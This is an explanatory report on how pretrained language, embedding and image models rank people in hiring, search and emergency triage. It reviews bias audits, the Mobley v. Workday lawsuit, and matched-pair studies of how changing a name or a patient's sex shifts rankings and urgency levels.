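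The summaries came from GPT-4o, Command-R and Mixtral 8x7B. The researchers scored each summary on reading ease, reading time, positive tone, subjectivity and regard for the person described, after checking with human resources staff that these measures reflected real preferences. They then tested whether changing the name changed the average scores. Changing the race that a name suggested made a significant difference in nearly 10% of tests, and changing the gender did so in about 1%. Mixtral was the most sensitive to race, at 15.62%. (The paper's abstract describes these as shares of summaries, but the calculation uses shares of statistical tests.)

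Selection was much less stable. When the researchers changed only the names on the top five CVs for each advert, an average of 45.75% fell out of the top five across four commercial embedding models from OpenAI, Cohere and Mistral. On its own, that figure would suggest that nearly half of the top applicants owed their place to their race or gender.

But swapping names within the same group, such as one White woman's name for another, had a similar effect. Replacing line breaks with spaces pushed 72.76% of the top five out of Mistral's ranking, and ten typing errors also disturbed the rankings. Much of the movement after changing race or gender therefore reflects general instability. An auditor who reports discrimination because a CV dropped after a name change may have found only that the model is sensitive to any edit.

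Instability should push about as many CVs out of the top five when names are changed in one direction as in the other, so a difference between the two directions is better evidence of bias. With Mistral's model, 63.28% of the top five dropped out when men's names were changed to women's, and 27.93% dropped out after the reverse change. Instability alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. With the other three models, more CVs dropped out when women's names were changed to men's. In 26 of 48 comparisons, the two directions differed by more than five percentage points.

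The favoured group also varied by model. White men were the largest group in the top 10% for 56 of 77 adverts with Mistral's model, while White women were the largest group for 37 adverts with Cohere's. An employer therefore cannot assume that a bias found in one embedding model exists in another, or that it favours the same group.

The researchers also added awards, clubs and volunteering that suggested the applicant's background. Changing both the name and these details from a White applicant's to a Black applicant's excluded 16.41 percentage points more CVs than changing the name alone. The reverse change added only 2.90 points.

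Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant also applied Wilson and Caliskan's chi-square test, and the share of significant results depended heavily on how they grouped the data. They found an uneven mix of groups in 3.66% of tests when they tested each advert separately, and in 30.68% when they combined all the adverts for an occupation. They attribute the rise mainly to larger samples, which make small differences easier to detect.

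### An audit with real applicants

Both studies put invented names on CVs and tested models outside working hiring systems. Audits of products in use are harder to find. In 2024, Wilson and Caliskan knew of no external audit of race or gender bias in AI tools for screening CVs.

A more recent audit covers HiredScore Spotlight, a product from the software company Workday that grades applicants from A to D on how well their qualifications match a job. At Workday's request, the consultancy Secretariat analysed applications for Workday's own jobs in the New York City area between September 2025 and February 2026. Secretariat finished the audit in March 2026 and found no evidence of disparate impact in the impact ratios, according to Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight*.

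This is better evidence about Spotlight than any test of a different model because it uses real applicants' grades. But it covers only one employer and the five job profiles with the most applications, and it leaves out anyone who did not give their race or gender. Workday warns that results may differ elsewhere. Similar average grades across groups also do not show whether one person's grade would change if only the name were different.

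### What the plaintiffs allege in *Mobley v. Workday*

Spotlight is one of the features at issue in the main American lawsuit over AI hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through companies that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. Some rejections came within hours. Mobley's CV lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and the plaintiffs argue that this could have indicated his race (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026).

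A hundred rejections are weak evidence of any particular cause. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance of success, about one in 2,700 people who sent 100 applications would be rejected every time. But chances vary widely between people and jobs, and people who keep getting rejected keep applying. The court would need evidence of how the software treated different groups.

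The plaintiffs now allege that Workday's software disadvantages Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. Workday denies this, saying that its tools assess qualifications, not protected characteristics, and that its customers control how they sort and reject applicants.

### What the court has decided

No court has found that Workday's software discriminates. The rulings so far concern which claims can go ahead and who can join them.

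The most important question for other software companies is whether a vendor can be liable when its customers do the hiring. In January 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Mobley had not given enough facts to treat Workday as an "employment agency", according to the law firm Proskauer. Mobley then argued that Workday acted as its customers' agent. This argument succeeded in July 2024, as Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains.

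The theory is that employers handed Workday part of the traditional work of hiring, including rejecting applicants. A company that does this work for an employer can be liable as its agent under federal discrimination law. Lin contrasted this with an employer that sorts applicants by age in a spreadsheet and refuses to interview the oldest. The spreadsheet's maker would not be liable, because the employer chose the criterion. Mobley alleges that Workday's software makes its own recommendations.

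Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate. The case continues on "disparate impact", which concerns practices that look neutral but harm a protected group more than others. The plaintiffs must show a significant disparity, identify a practice and prove that it caused the disparity.

In May 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed an opt-in collective action against Workday for age discrimination. Its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 or over who have applied for jobs since September 2020 and whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. The employer must have received that result, or the software must have rejected the applicant automatically. An applicant with a "low" skills score could qualify even if a person made the final decision. At this stage the court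 asked only whether the allegations were plausible and similar enough to notify applicants of the case.

On 22 June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California law, including those of people who live and applied for jobs outside California. The plaintiffs allege that Workday ran the screening from its California headquarters, and Lin ruled that this was enough for state law to apply, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday had argued that it could not be liable under state law if its customer would not be. The court disagreed because an agent that carries out hiring functions can be directly liable for its own discrimination, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*.

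The same ruling let a disability claim proceed. The plaintiff alleges that the software can infer illness from proxies such as gaps in employment. Workday had objected only that the plaintiff lacked permission to add the claim, so the ruling does not settle whether the software makes such inferences. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants for procedural reasons.

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify the case as a class action. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. In its filings, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of these people. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data did not include it, and gave no opinion on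 causation.

Workday also notes that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This weakens any inference from rejections alone, but it does not rule out discrimination by the software, because most applications end in rejection or silence anyway. A better test would compare the rejection rates of older and younger applicants at employers that had the feature on and at employers that had it off. The court will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

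### How little is public about the training

The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on data about employers' existing staff, and that the AI learns to favor applicants who resemble those staff. Workday disputes this. If the plaintiffs are right, that preference would come from the employers' data rather than from a general model's pretraining.

According to the public descriptions, Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from the job posting and the application, compares them, and reports a result such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two companies built these three features and trained them on different data, and that each customer chooses which to switch on.

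None of this establishes whether any of the features uses a pretrained embedding model, or which examples its developers used. The case matters for the law on vendors, but it is not yet evidence that associations from pretraining affect real hiring decisions. Wilson and Caliskan's results cannot provide that evidence, because they concern different models.

### What to look for in a screening system

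An employer can learn more about its own screening system than any outsider can. It should find out which embedding model the system uses, whether that model receives names, how much of a long CV it processes, and where the cutoff falls. It can then rerun a sample of old applications with names associated with a different group and count how many people cross the cutoff in each direction. For comparison, it also needs a baseline count, from changing names within the same group and altering the line breaks.

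| What the reruns show | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Same-group names and line breaks move as many people as a change of race or gender, with no consistent direction | The ranking is unstable |
| More people drop out when names change from White to Black than the reverse | The score depends on race or on something that accompanies it |
| The difference disappears when the names are equally common | The model may be penalising rare names |
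| The difference appears in the purchased model before the employer trains it | The employer inherited the association |
| The difference appears only after training on the employer's records | Those records probably taught it |

An inherited association is most likely when the purchased model already favours one group by more than the baseline, and does so consistently across many CVs and job descriptions. Even then, the employer cannot tell whether the association came from the developer's pretraining or its later training unless the employer can also test the original language model.

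The employer should repeat the tests with names removed and with colleges, clubs or career gaps changed one at a time. If a line break can still change who gets an interview, the ranking is too unstable to use as a cutoff, whether or not it favours any group.

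## Search ranking

A search engine keeps everyone on the list, whereas a hiring system with a cutoff passes only some applicants to a recruiter. But most people look only at the top of the list, so a low position can hurt a freelancer or jobseeker almost as much as a rejection.

### Retrievers, rerankers and the cost of a lower position

Large search systems usually work in two stages. First, a retriever picks a few hundred candidates from a collection that may hold millions. Some retrievers match keywords, while others compare embeddings, as the systems that rank CVs do. A reranker then processes the query together with those candidates to reorder them. Doing this for the whole collection would take too much computing. A pretrained model can do either job. Because the reranker only reorders what the retriever picked, it can't restore a person the retriever left out.

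Researchers often approximate the attention users pay to a search result by giving position *i* a weight of 1/log₂(1 + *i*), as in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026). First place gets a weight of 1, third place 0.5 and eleventh place 0.28. This formula is a convention, and real users may stop reading sooner than it implies.

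Suppose a family searches a care agency's website for a nurse, and the site shows ten profiles per page. The third profile scores 0.731, the next eight run from 0.730 down to 0.723 in steps of 0.001, and the twelfth scores 0.715. If a man's name lowers the third profile's score by 0.009, the profile falls to eleventh place with 0.722. Its score drops by only about 1%, but the weight given to its position drops by 44%, and it moves to the second page, which many families will never open. If the scores had been farther apart, losing 0.009 might not have changed the profile's rank.

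### CLIP and image search

CLIP, the OpenAI model that learns to match web pictures with their captions, can run an image search without further training. The system embeds the query and every picture, then ranks the pictures by their similarity to the query. If CLIP has learned to link "nurse" with women, a search for "nurse" will tend to rank pictures of men in scrubs lower. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) gives a more harmful example: if derogatory text often accompanies pictures of women, CLIP will learn to link such pictures with negative sentiment.

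CLIP's makers tested it for such associations. In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) had the model label 10,000 pictures of people. The possible labels were 14 combinations of race and gender, three crime-related labels ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person") and four non-human ones ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan").

| Share of pictures given | Black | White | Indian | Latino | Middle Eastern | Southeast Asian | East Asian |
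|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A crime-related label | 16.4% | 24.9% | 24.4% | 10.8% | 19.7% | 4.4% | 1.3% |
| A non-human label | 14.4% | 5.5% | 7.6% | 3.7% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% |

Pictures of Black people got non-human labels far more often than pictures of any other group, but pictures of White and Indian people got crime-related labels most often. Pictures of men got crime-related labels more often than pictures of women (16.5% vs. 9.8%).

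The results also depended on which labels were available. The model gave a crime-related or non-human label to 29.5% of pictures of people aged 10 to 19. Adding the label "child" reduced this to 14.7%, but barely changed the figure for people in their thirties. Whoever writes the list of labels can therefore cause or prevent much of the harm without changing the model.

Agarwal and colleagues also tested CLIP on portraits of members of Congress, with 300 occupations as possible labels. Among labels that CLIP gave a probability of at least 4%, the top ones for both genders included "lawmaker" and "legislator". When they lowered the threshold to 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

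These weak associations may matter more in a search than in labelling. A labelling system can discard low probabilities, but a search engine usually returns its best match, however poor. Someone who searched those portraits for "housekeeper" would still get a first result, and a weak association could determine whose face it was. The percentages in the table do not predict anyone's rank, however, because labelling compares several labels for one picture, while searching compares many pictures for one query.

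In the model card on Hugging Face's *clip vit base patch32* page, OpenAI puts every deployed use of CLIP out of scope, commercial or not. It advises against even experimental image search in a constrained setting without thorough testing on a fixed set of categories, because CLIP's performance varies so much with the categories. A public search box has no fixed set, since people can type anything into it. OpenAI also rules out surveillance and facial recognition, however well the model performs.

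Wang, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, tested CLIP on search itself. They took captions from two public photo collections and removed the gender, so that "a man with a red helmet" became "a person with a red helmet". For each query they looked at the top ten pictures and calculated

(men's pictures − women's pictures) / (men's pictures + women's pictures),

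leaving out pictures that showed both or neither. CLIP averaged 0.26 on the smaller test from the MS-COCO collection, which corresponds to about 63 pictures of men for every 37 of women. On Flickr30K it averaged 0.36, or about 68 to 32.

These figures are measured against an equal split, not against the mix of pictures in the collection. If most of the pictures show men, a system that picked at random would also score above zero. A second test avoids this problem. For each of 100 occupations, the researchers measured how similar the job title was, on average, to Google's pictures of men and of women in that job. The typical gap between the two averages was 0.0111, more than the 0.009 that moved the nurse from third place to eleventh. The pictures may also have differed in other ways, so gender may not explain the whole gap.

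Deleting the 100 numbers in each embedding that carried the most information about gender cut the typical gap to 0.0064. It also made search slightly less accurate. On the MS-COCO test, the share of searches with the right picture in the top ten fell from 88% to 86%. But the gap grew for doctors and police officers, so anyone who uses this fix should check each occupation that matters to them.

### Neural rankers against keyword matching

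Keyword matching is a useful baseline for ranking text because it uses no pretrained model. *Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?* (Rekabsaz and Schedl, 2020) compares six neural rankers with BM25, a standard formula that scores a passage by the query words it contains. The comparison used 1,765 queries that don't refer to gender, such as "what is the meaning of resurrect", and 8.8 million passages from the MS MARCO collection.

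The simplest measure is the share of top passages with a male word, such as "he" or "man", minus the share with a female word. In the top ten, the difference was 3.9 percentage points for BM25, 5.6 for the smaller of two BERT rankers and 5.2 for the larger. Across all the models, measures and list lengths, the neural rankers' results were more skewed towards male words than BM25's in 92 of 96 comparisons.

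Part of this lean towards male words seems to come from pretraining. The researchers trained four of the rankers twice, once starting from pretrained word embeddings and once from random numbers. In 53 of 64 comparisons, the pretrained version leaned at least as far towards male words. This is good evidence that pretraining increases the lean, but the differences were mostly a fraction of a percentage point.

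ConvKNRM, the most accurate neural ranker apart from the BERT models, was barely more skewed than BM25 on some measures, so higher accuracy did not always bring a much stronger skew.

The size of the gap may not be typical of ordinary searches, because Rekabsaz and Schedl started from the queries with the most gendered results and then removed those that mentioned gender. Counting words is also crude. *Towards Fair Rankings* (Mousavian, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a passage about a boy who arrives at a clinic with "his mother". The passage contains both male and female words, so it counts as neutral.

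Matched texts are a better test. Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, used documents in male, female and neutral versions that were otherwise the same. They copied internal values from a model's run on one version into its run on another and measured how far the relevance score moved. In all five retrievers they tested, the difference began in the input embeddings of the gendered words and reached the score through attention heads, mostly in the late layers. (Attention heads are the parts of a model that combine information from different words.)

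The same heads also respond to words that the query and document share, so an engineer who removes the gender signal from them may also make the search worse. Switching the heads off reduced the score differences overall, but not for some of the pairs with the largest gaps, where the neutral word also appeared in the query.

### The perplexity trap

The most direct argument that a pretraining objective affects search ranking is that it leads retrievers to favor predictable text. A language model's perplexity on a text is the exponential of its average penalty per word. Perplexity is 2 if the model gives every word a probability of 0.5, and 10 if it gives every word 0.1. Text from a large language model usually has lower perplexity than human writing, because these models tend to choose probable words. Several earlier studies found that neural retrievers often rank such text above human text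 with the same meaning. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Perplexity Trap* that low perplexity is the cause.

In one experiment, Llama 2 rewrote documents at several "temperatures", a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely words. Human annotators found few differences in quality between the versions. As the temperature fell, perplexity fell and the average relevance score from a retriever called ANCE rose, with correlations stronger than −0.8 in three datasets. These correlations are between averages at a handful of temperatures, so they are much stronger than correlations across single documents would be.

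The next problem is that a document's meaning affects both its perplexity and its relevance. To separate the two, Wang, Dai and colleagues used the source of a text, human or machine, as an instrumental variable, meaning something that shifts the suspected cause without otherwise affecting the result. A first regression predicts perplexity from the source. A second predicts the relevance score from that predicted perplexity. With only two sources, the estimated effect comes down to a ratio:

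effect = (average score of rewrites − average score of originals) / (average perplexity of rewrites − average perplexity of originals)

If rewriting raised scores by 0.5 and lowered perplexity by 10, the effect would be −0.05 per unit of perplexity. Across six retrievers and three datasets, 16 of the 18 estimates were negative, and 10 of those were statistically significant.

The ratio is valid only if rewriting affects the score through perplexity alone, which is a strong assumption. Huang and colleagues found that machine-written passages also use more specific vocabulary and are often shorter. If a retriever scores passages with specific words higher, the calculation counts that increase as an effect of perplexity.

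The last step explains why pretraining would have this effect. BERT learns to fill in masked words, and developers then fine-tune it to place a query's embedding near those of relevant documents. Wang, Dai and colleagues derive this relationship between the two penalties:

∂L(retrieval)/∂d = K ⊙ ∂L(language)/∂d

Here d is the document's embedding, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and every entry of K is positive. A small change to the embedding that lowers the language penalty by making the text more predictable would therefore also raise the document's relevance score. The derivation assumes that a query and its relevant document have embeddings that point in the same direction, that fine-tuning preserves the link between embeddings and words, and that the retriever averages its word embeddings. Many retrievers, including at least one in the experiments, do not.

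If this explanation were complete, a retriever would favour machine-written text before anyone trained it on relevance labels. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, tested this with Contriever, which is available with and without such training. On a set of scientific claims, the version trained without labels ranked a relevant human passage first for 27.7% of queries and a machine rewrite first for 22.7%. After fine-tuning on MS MARCO, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%. Other retrievers trained without labels favoured human text on one dataset and machine text on another.

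Xion and Nejdl also measured perplexity with the retrievers' own encoders. The lower-perplexity version of a passage got the higher relevance score only about half the time, and 42.2% of the time for one version of Contriever. This is evidence against perplexity as the main cause. However, the perplexity measurements may be poor because they attached BERT's original word-prediction layer to retrievers that had since changed.

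Huang and colleagues' explanation fits both sets of results better. In MS MARCO, the passages that people marked as relevant are more fluent, on average, than the rest of the collection. A retriever trained on those labels can learn to treat fluency as a sign of relevance, and so rank machine-written text higher. When the researchers drew the irrelevant examples from passages that were relevant to other queries, and so equally fluent, the bias towards machine text fell from 0.097 to 0.023, on a scale where 1 means that only machine text appears in the top five. The resulting retriever was less accurate.

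Pretraining may still enable a retriever to detect fluent text, but whether the retriever ranks that text higher seems to depend on relevance training. A buyer should therefore ask about the relevance data as well as the original model. None of these studies ranked people's profiles, so they do not show whether a nurse who writes plainly would rank below one who has a chatbot polish the text.

### Rerankers that reason first

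Some newer rerankers write out a chain of reasoning before they score a document. This might lead the model to consider the query more carefully, or to produce a plausible justification for a skewed order. *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (Samuel, Van Durme and Yang, 2026) compared three reasoning rerankers with three others on searches of English Wikipedia.

Their fairness measure, Attention-Weighted Rank Fairness, starts from exposure. If the top three results are about a man, a man and a woman, their position weights are 1, 0.63 and 0.5, so the woman gets a third of the places but only 23% of the exposure. The measure compares each group's share of exposure with a target that combines its share of the relevant articles with world population figures:

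AWRF = 1 − (Jensen–Shannon divergence between actual and target exposure)

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match, so a perfect score is 1. With a target of half men and half women, the three results above would score about 0.94.

All six rerankers scored between 0.33 and 0.35 on fairness, whether or not they used reasoning, and so did the rankings they started from. Relevance ranged from 0.247 to a perfect 1.000. The fairness scores look very low because they cover eight attributes at once, including gender, occupation and geography, and ten results cannot represent every combination of groups. When the researchers scored attributes separately on rankings with nearly perfect relevance, most scored between 0.8 and 0.97. The geography of an article's subject consistently scored lowest.

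Samuel and colleagues conclude that reasoning neither improves nor harms fairness. Their statistical test supports this only weakly, because it treats scores that differ by less than 0.05 as equivalent, and the scores ranged over only about 0.02. A measure that hardly changes when relevance quadruples may also be too insensitive to detect a modest change. Still, their explanation is plausible: developers trained these rerankers only for relevance, and the text often does not mention the attributes in question.

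For someone choosing a reranker, the result is a reason not to pay for reasoning in the hope of fairer rankings.

### The LinkedIn dispute

In November 2025, women on LinkedIn began changing their profiles to see whether the site showed men's posts to more people. *Does white men's content get seen by more people on LinkedIn?* (Hinchliffe, 2025) describes three cases. Lucy Ferguson changed her name for 24 hours and reported an 818% rise in impressions (the number of times LinkedIn displayed her content) compared with the previous seven days. Rosie Taylor changed only her gender setting and reported reaching 220% more people. Cass Cooper's visibility fell, which she attributed to her profile now registering as a Black man's.

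The increases are large, but the experiments had no controls. Reach can vary greatly between posts, and a post about a popular experiment may attract attention just because the experiment is popular. People who saw a dramatic change were also more likely to talk about it than people who saw none.

LinkedIn denied the charge. Sakshi Jain, its head of responsible AI, wrote that its systems do not use age, race or gender to decide how visible a post is, and that they use signals such as position, industry, network and activity. She also objected that side-by-side snapshots are unreliable because the amount of content on the site keeps growing.

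That objection is fair, but even if gender is not a signal, position and network can act as proxies for it. Hinchliffe points out that men would have an advantage on such signals because they have one in business generally. The denial also does not rule out that a model in the system processes names or photographs, from which it could pick up gender indirectly. The evidence from both sides is inconclusive.

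A matched-pair audit inside LinkedIn could show whether an author's apparent gender changes the ranking. The company, or an outside auditor with access, would take several thousand real posts and rank each viewer's feed twice at the same moment, changing only the author's name, photograph and gender setting. The auditor would then count how many posts rose and fell, and compare those counts with the counts from swaps between two names of the same gender.

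Users cannot run this test because they cannot show the same post to the same people twice. A few hundred volunteers could improve on the original experiments by choosing at random who changes their profile and when. But readers may respond differently to a man's name, and LinkedIn uses activity as a signal, so a difference in reach could come from the readers or the ranking system. Finding out whether proxies hold women's posts back would also require LinkedIn to publish the reach of men's and women's posts that get equally good responses from the people who see them.

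## Clinical triage

Emergency departments also rank people, and a patient ranked too low may get sicker while waiting. A nurse normally sets the order soon after each patient arrives, a step called triage. Researchers are now testing language models that read the nurse's notes and suggest how urgent each case is. Unlike a recruiter, a triage nurse sometimes has good reason to consider a person's sex or age, so an auditor cannot treat every effect of such attributes on the model's suggestions as a fault.

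### Triage levels and the cost of each error

American hospitals mostly use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which has five levels.

| Level | Patient |
|---|---|
| 1 | Needs immediate life-saving treatment |
| 2 | High risk, confused, or in severe pain or distress |
| 3 | Stable, likely to need two or more resources, such as blood tests and a scan |
| 4 | Stable, likely to need one resource |
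| 5 | Stable, likely to need none |

Under-triage means rating a patient as less urgent than they are, and over-triage means rating them as more urgent. People often make both errors. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of several hospitals in which only 34.1% of children's visits got the correct urgency level, and a study of adults in which staff recognised only about 66% of high-urgency patients.

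Under-triage can delay treatment that a patient needs within minutes. Over-triage uses up beds and staff time, so other patients wait longer. Many triage systems still accept some over-triage as a deliberate safety margin, as Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*.

A small calculation shows how large that margin can be. Suppose a nurse is choosing between levels 2 and 3 for a patient who has a probability *p* of a dangerous condition. Let U be the cost of under-triaging a dangerous case and O the cost of over-triaging a harmless one. Level 3 has an expected cost of *p*U and level 2 has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)O, so level 2 is the better choice when

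*p* > O / (O + U).

If a missed emergency is 49 times as bad as a needless rush, the threshold is 1/50, or 2%, so the nurse should choose level 2 even though 49 out of 50 such patients may turn out to be fine.

The usual training method does not distinguish between underestimating and overestimating a patient's urgency. When a language model learns to reproduce the urgency levels nurses assigned, its penalty depends only on the probability it gave to the nurse's choice. The penalty is the same whether the remaining probability goes to a lower level or a higher one. A hospital therefore has to count the two errors separately, because a single accuracy figure combines them.

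### When sex should change the urgency

Suppose a 28-year-old has sudden pain low in the abdomen and feels faint. If the patient is a woman, the cause could be an ectopic pregnancy, which grows outside the womb and can cause fatal bleeding. If the risk of this is 5% and the risk of all other dangerous causes together is 1%, a threshold of 2% puts the woman at level 2 and a man with the same symptoms at level 3. A model that ignored sex here would be dangerous, but sex is only a proxy for possible pregnancy, and a pregnancy test would be better evidence.

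A sweating 55-year-old with crushing chest pain might have a 15% risk of a heart attack if he is a man and 8% if she is a woman, because heart attacks are more common in men of that age. Both figures are far above 2%, so both patients belong at level 2. A model that gave them different urgency levels because of the difference in risk would be misusing a true fact. People seem to make this mistake already. Guerra-Adames and colleagues cite research in which women with acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks, were more likely than men to be rated low urgency.

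Hospital records cannot show how much heart attack risk really differs between women and men, because the records depend on doctors' past decisions. If doctors investigate women's chest pain less thoroughly than men's, they will miss more heart attacks in women, and the recorded risk for women will be too low. Health spending understated the needs of Black patients in a similar way.

A model can also exaggerate a difference that does exist. When Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 write example patients with various diseases, it overstated real differences in how common the diseases are in different groups, as reported in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases in health care*. Triage is a different task from writing example patients, however. UCLA's *Conversational artificial intelligence/large language model can accurately diagnose and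 triage health conditions* reports another early test, in which GPT-4 diagnosed and triaged cases about as well as board-certified physicians and its performance did not vary with race or ethnicity.

### Changing the patient's sex in Bordeaux

Guerra-Adames and colleagues ran a matched-pair audit on records from Bordeaux University Hospital in France. They started with 520,621 adult emergency admissions and kept 144,888, all from 2016 to 2021. They left out level 1 patients, whom staff often take straight to resuscitation, and patients with conditions specific to one sex, such as pregnancy.

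They fine-tuned Mistral NeMo, an open language model, on half of these records to predict the level the nurse had chosen. On the other half (72,444 records), the model's agreement with the nurses was 0.718 on weighted kappa, a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Published figures for agreement between human experts range from 0.61 to 0.81.

A second language model then changed the patient's sex in each record. It was given seven worked examples and instructed to leave all clinical details unchanged while rewriting the sex field, the account of the current illness and the medical history. In French, this also means changing many adjectives and participles. Two reviewers, one of them an emergency doctor, checked 500 of the rewritten records and judged none a failure.

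| Change to the record | Prediction became more urgent | Prediction became less urgent | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man to woman | 3.6% | 4.9% | 1.3 points less urgent |
| Woman to man | 4.6% | 3.8% | 0.8 points more urgent |

The decision effect, weighted by the number of men and women, is 1.1 percentage points, meaning the female version of a record was that much more likely than the male version to get a less urgent level. The average difference was about a hundredth of a level. The imbalance was largest for patients at level 3.

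The effect is small, but it is unlikely to be a side effect of the rewriting, which would have shifted predictions the same way whether the patient's sex was changed from male to female or the reverse. That did happen when the researchers changed only one kind of cue. Changing only the sex field made predictions less urgent on balance in both cases, and changing only the text made them more urgent, perhaps because the field and the text no longer matched. An auditor who wants to measure the effect of sex should therefore change every cue together.

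Some of the individual changes may also have been medically justified. The researchers removed known pregnancies, but women with unexplained abdominal pain could have stayed in the data, and a possible ectopic pregnancy would make the female version more urgent. That cannot explain a net shift toward rating the female versions as less urgent.

The team repeated the audit on 76,432 admissions to a Boston hospital and found an effect of 2.2 points. The swap changed 28.2% of the Boston model's predictions, compared with 8.4% in Bordeaux. The Boston text came from discharge notes, which doctors write long after triage. Moving a patient from triage level 3 to level 4 in Boston may only mean that the nurse expects fewer tests, while in Bordeaux it more directly means a longer target time for seeing a doctor.

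### Neutral notes and a model with no general pretraining

Guerra-Adames and colleagues tested one remedy, using only the Boston data. They deleted the sex field, had a model rewrite the notes in neutral language, and retrained the triage model. The original model had rated men 0.033 of a level more urgent than women on average. After the change, the gap was 0.0005, indistinguishable from zero. Agreement with the nurses rose slightly, from 0.603 to 0.627. Scrubbed CVs still contained enough proxies to reveal gender most of the time, but any proxies left in these notes had almost no effect on the average prediction.

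A hospital should not apply this remedy to every patient, because it would hide the patient's sex, which could be vital for the 28-year-old with abdominal pain. The study avoided most of this problem by excluding conditions specific to one sex, but an emergency department has to handle those too.

To test whether pretraining caused the shift, the researchers trained another model from random weights, using only the Bordeaux records, and compared it with Mistral NeMo on two measures of imbalance.

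| | Pretrained, then fine-tuned | Bordeaux records only |
|---|---|---|
| Extra moves to a less urgent level when men become women | 1.12 points | 1.00 point |
| Extra moves to a more urgent level when women become men | 1.01 points | 0.37 points |

They conclude that general pretraining was not the main cause, although it may slightly increase the effect. The first claim is convincing, because a model trained only on the hospital's records still showed most of the imbalance. It also fits what Steed and colleagues found when they trained a biography classifier from random weights. How much pretraining adds is less clear. Mistral NeMo has 12 billion parameters and the other model about 330 million, and their designs differ, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference between the columns.

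The imbalance appeared mainly when the triage nurse was female and was close to zero when the nurse was male, which also suggests that it came from the records. The model received the nurse's sex as an input, so it could learn a different pattern of decisions for each group. The data do not show why the nurses' decisions would differ.

### Does a steadier model still notice what matters?

In one recent audit, fine-tuning on hospital records mostly reduced bias, even though such records can teach a model to discriminate. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, tested ten open models on 352 cases from an American children's hospital. Each model assigned an ESI level, then assigned one again after the researchers added one line, such as "Language: Requires interpreter at triage". The prompt told the models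 to ignore such details.

One of the models was Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model from Alibaba. Another was a version the team had fine-tuned on 117,247 case summaries labelled with the triage levels nurses assigned, plus 245 teaching cases. Across all the added details, the base model changed its answer 16.0% of the time and the fine-tuned model 5.3%.

A steady model can still be inaccurate. The last column below comes from accuracy tests on almost the same cases, which Aljohani and colleagues published earlier in the year.

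| Model | Unchanged by a demographic detail | Unchanged by a socioeconomic detail | Disagreed with the nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 95.4% | 94.9% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.8% | 83.2% | 51.7% |
| MedLLaMA2-7B | 89.5% | 93.3% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47.2% | 43.2% | 52.6% |
| MedGemma-27B-Text-IT | 28.3% | 29.3% | 50.0% |

MedLLaMA2-7B, a medical model, was nearly as steady as the fine-tuned Qwen, but it disagreed with the nurses on most cases, almost always by rating the child too urgent. Steadiness alone doesn't make a model useful, since a model that put every child at level 2 would be perfectly steady.

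The fine-tuned Qwen did not become stable this way, since its disagreements with the nurses halved and under-triage fell from 20.7% to 13.4%. But when doctors reviewed the first 100 test cases, they agreed with the nurse in only 74, so a model could match the nurses more closely by copying their mistakes. The team also chose unusually well-documented cases, so the model would probably do worse on hurried notes.

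The team also added facts that should raise the urgency, to check that the fine-tuned model had not learned to ignore whatever came at the end of a case. With "actively seizing on arrival", the fine-tuned model raised the urgency in every case and the base model in 85.8%. With severe breathing difficulty and low oxygen, the figures were 92.6% and 85.8%. With a line about needing tests, scans, fluids and drugs, the fine-tuned model raised the urgency in only 39.5% of cases. In many of the others the urgency was already at its highest level, but the model lowered it in 5.1% of cases, compared with 1.4% for the base model.

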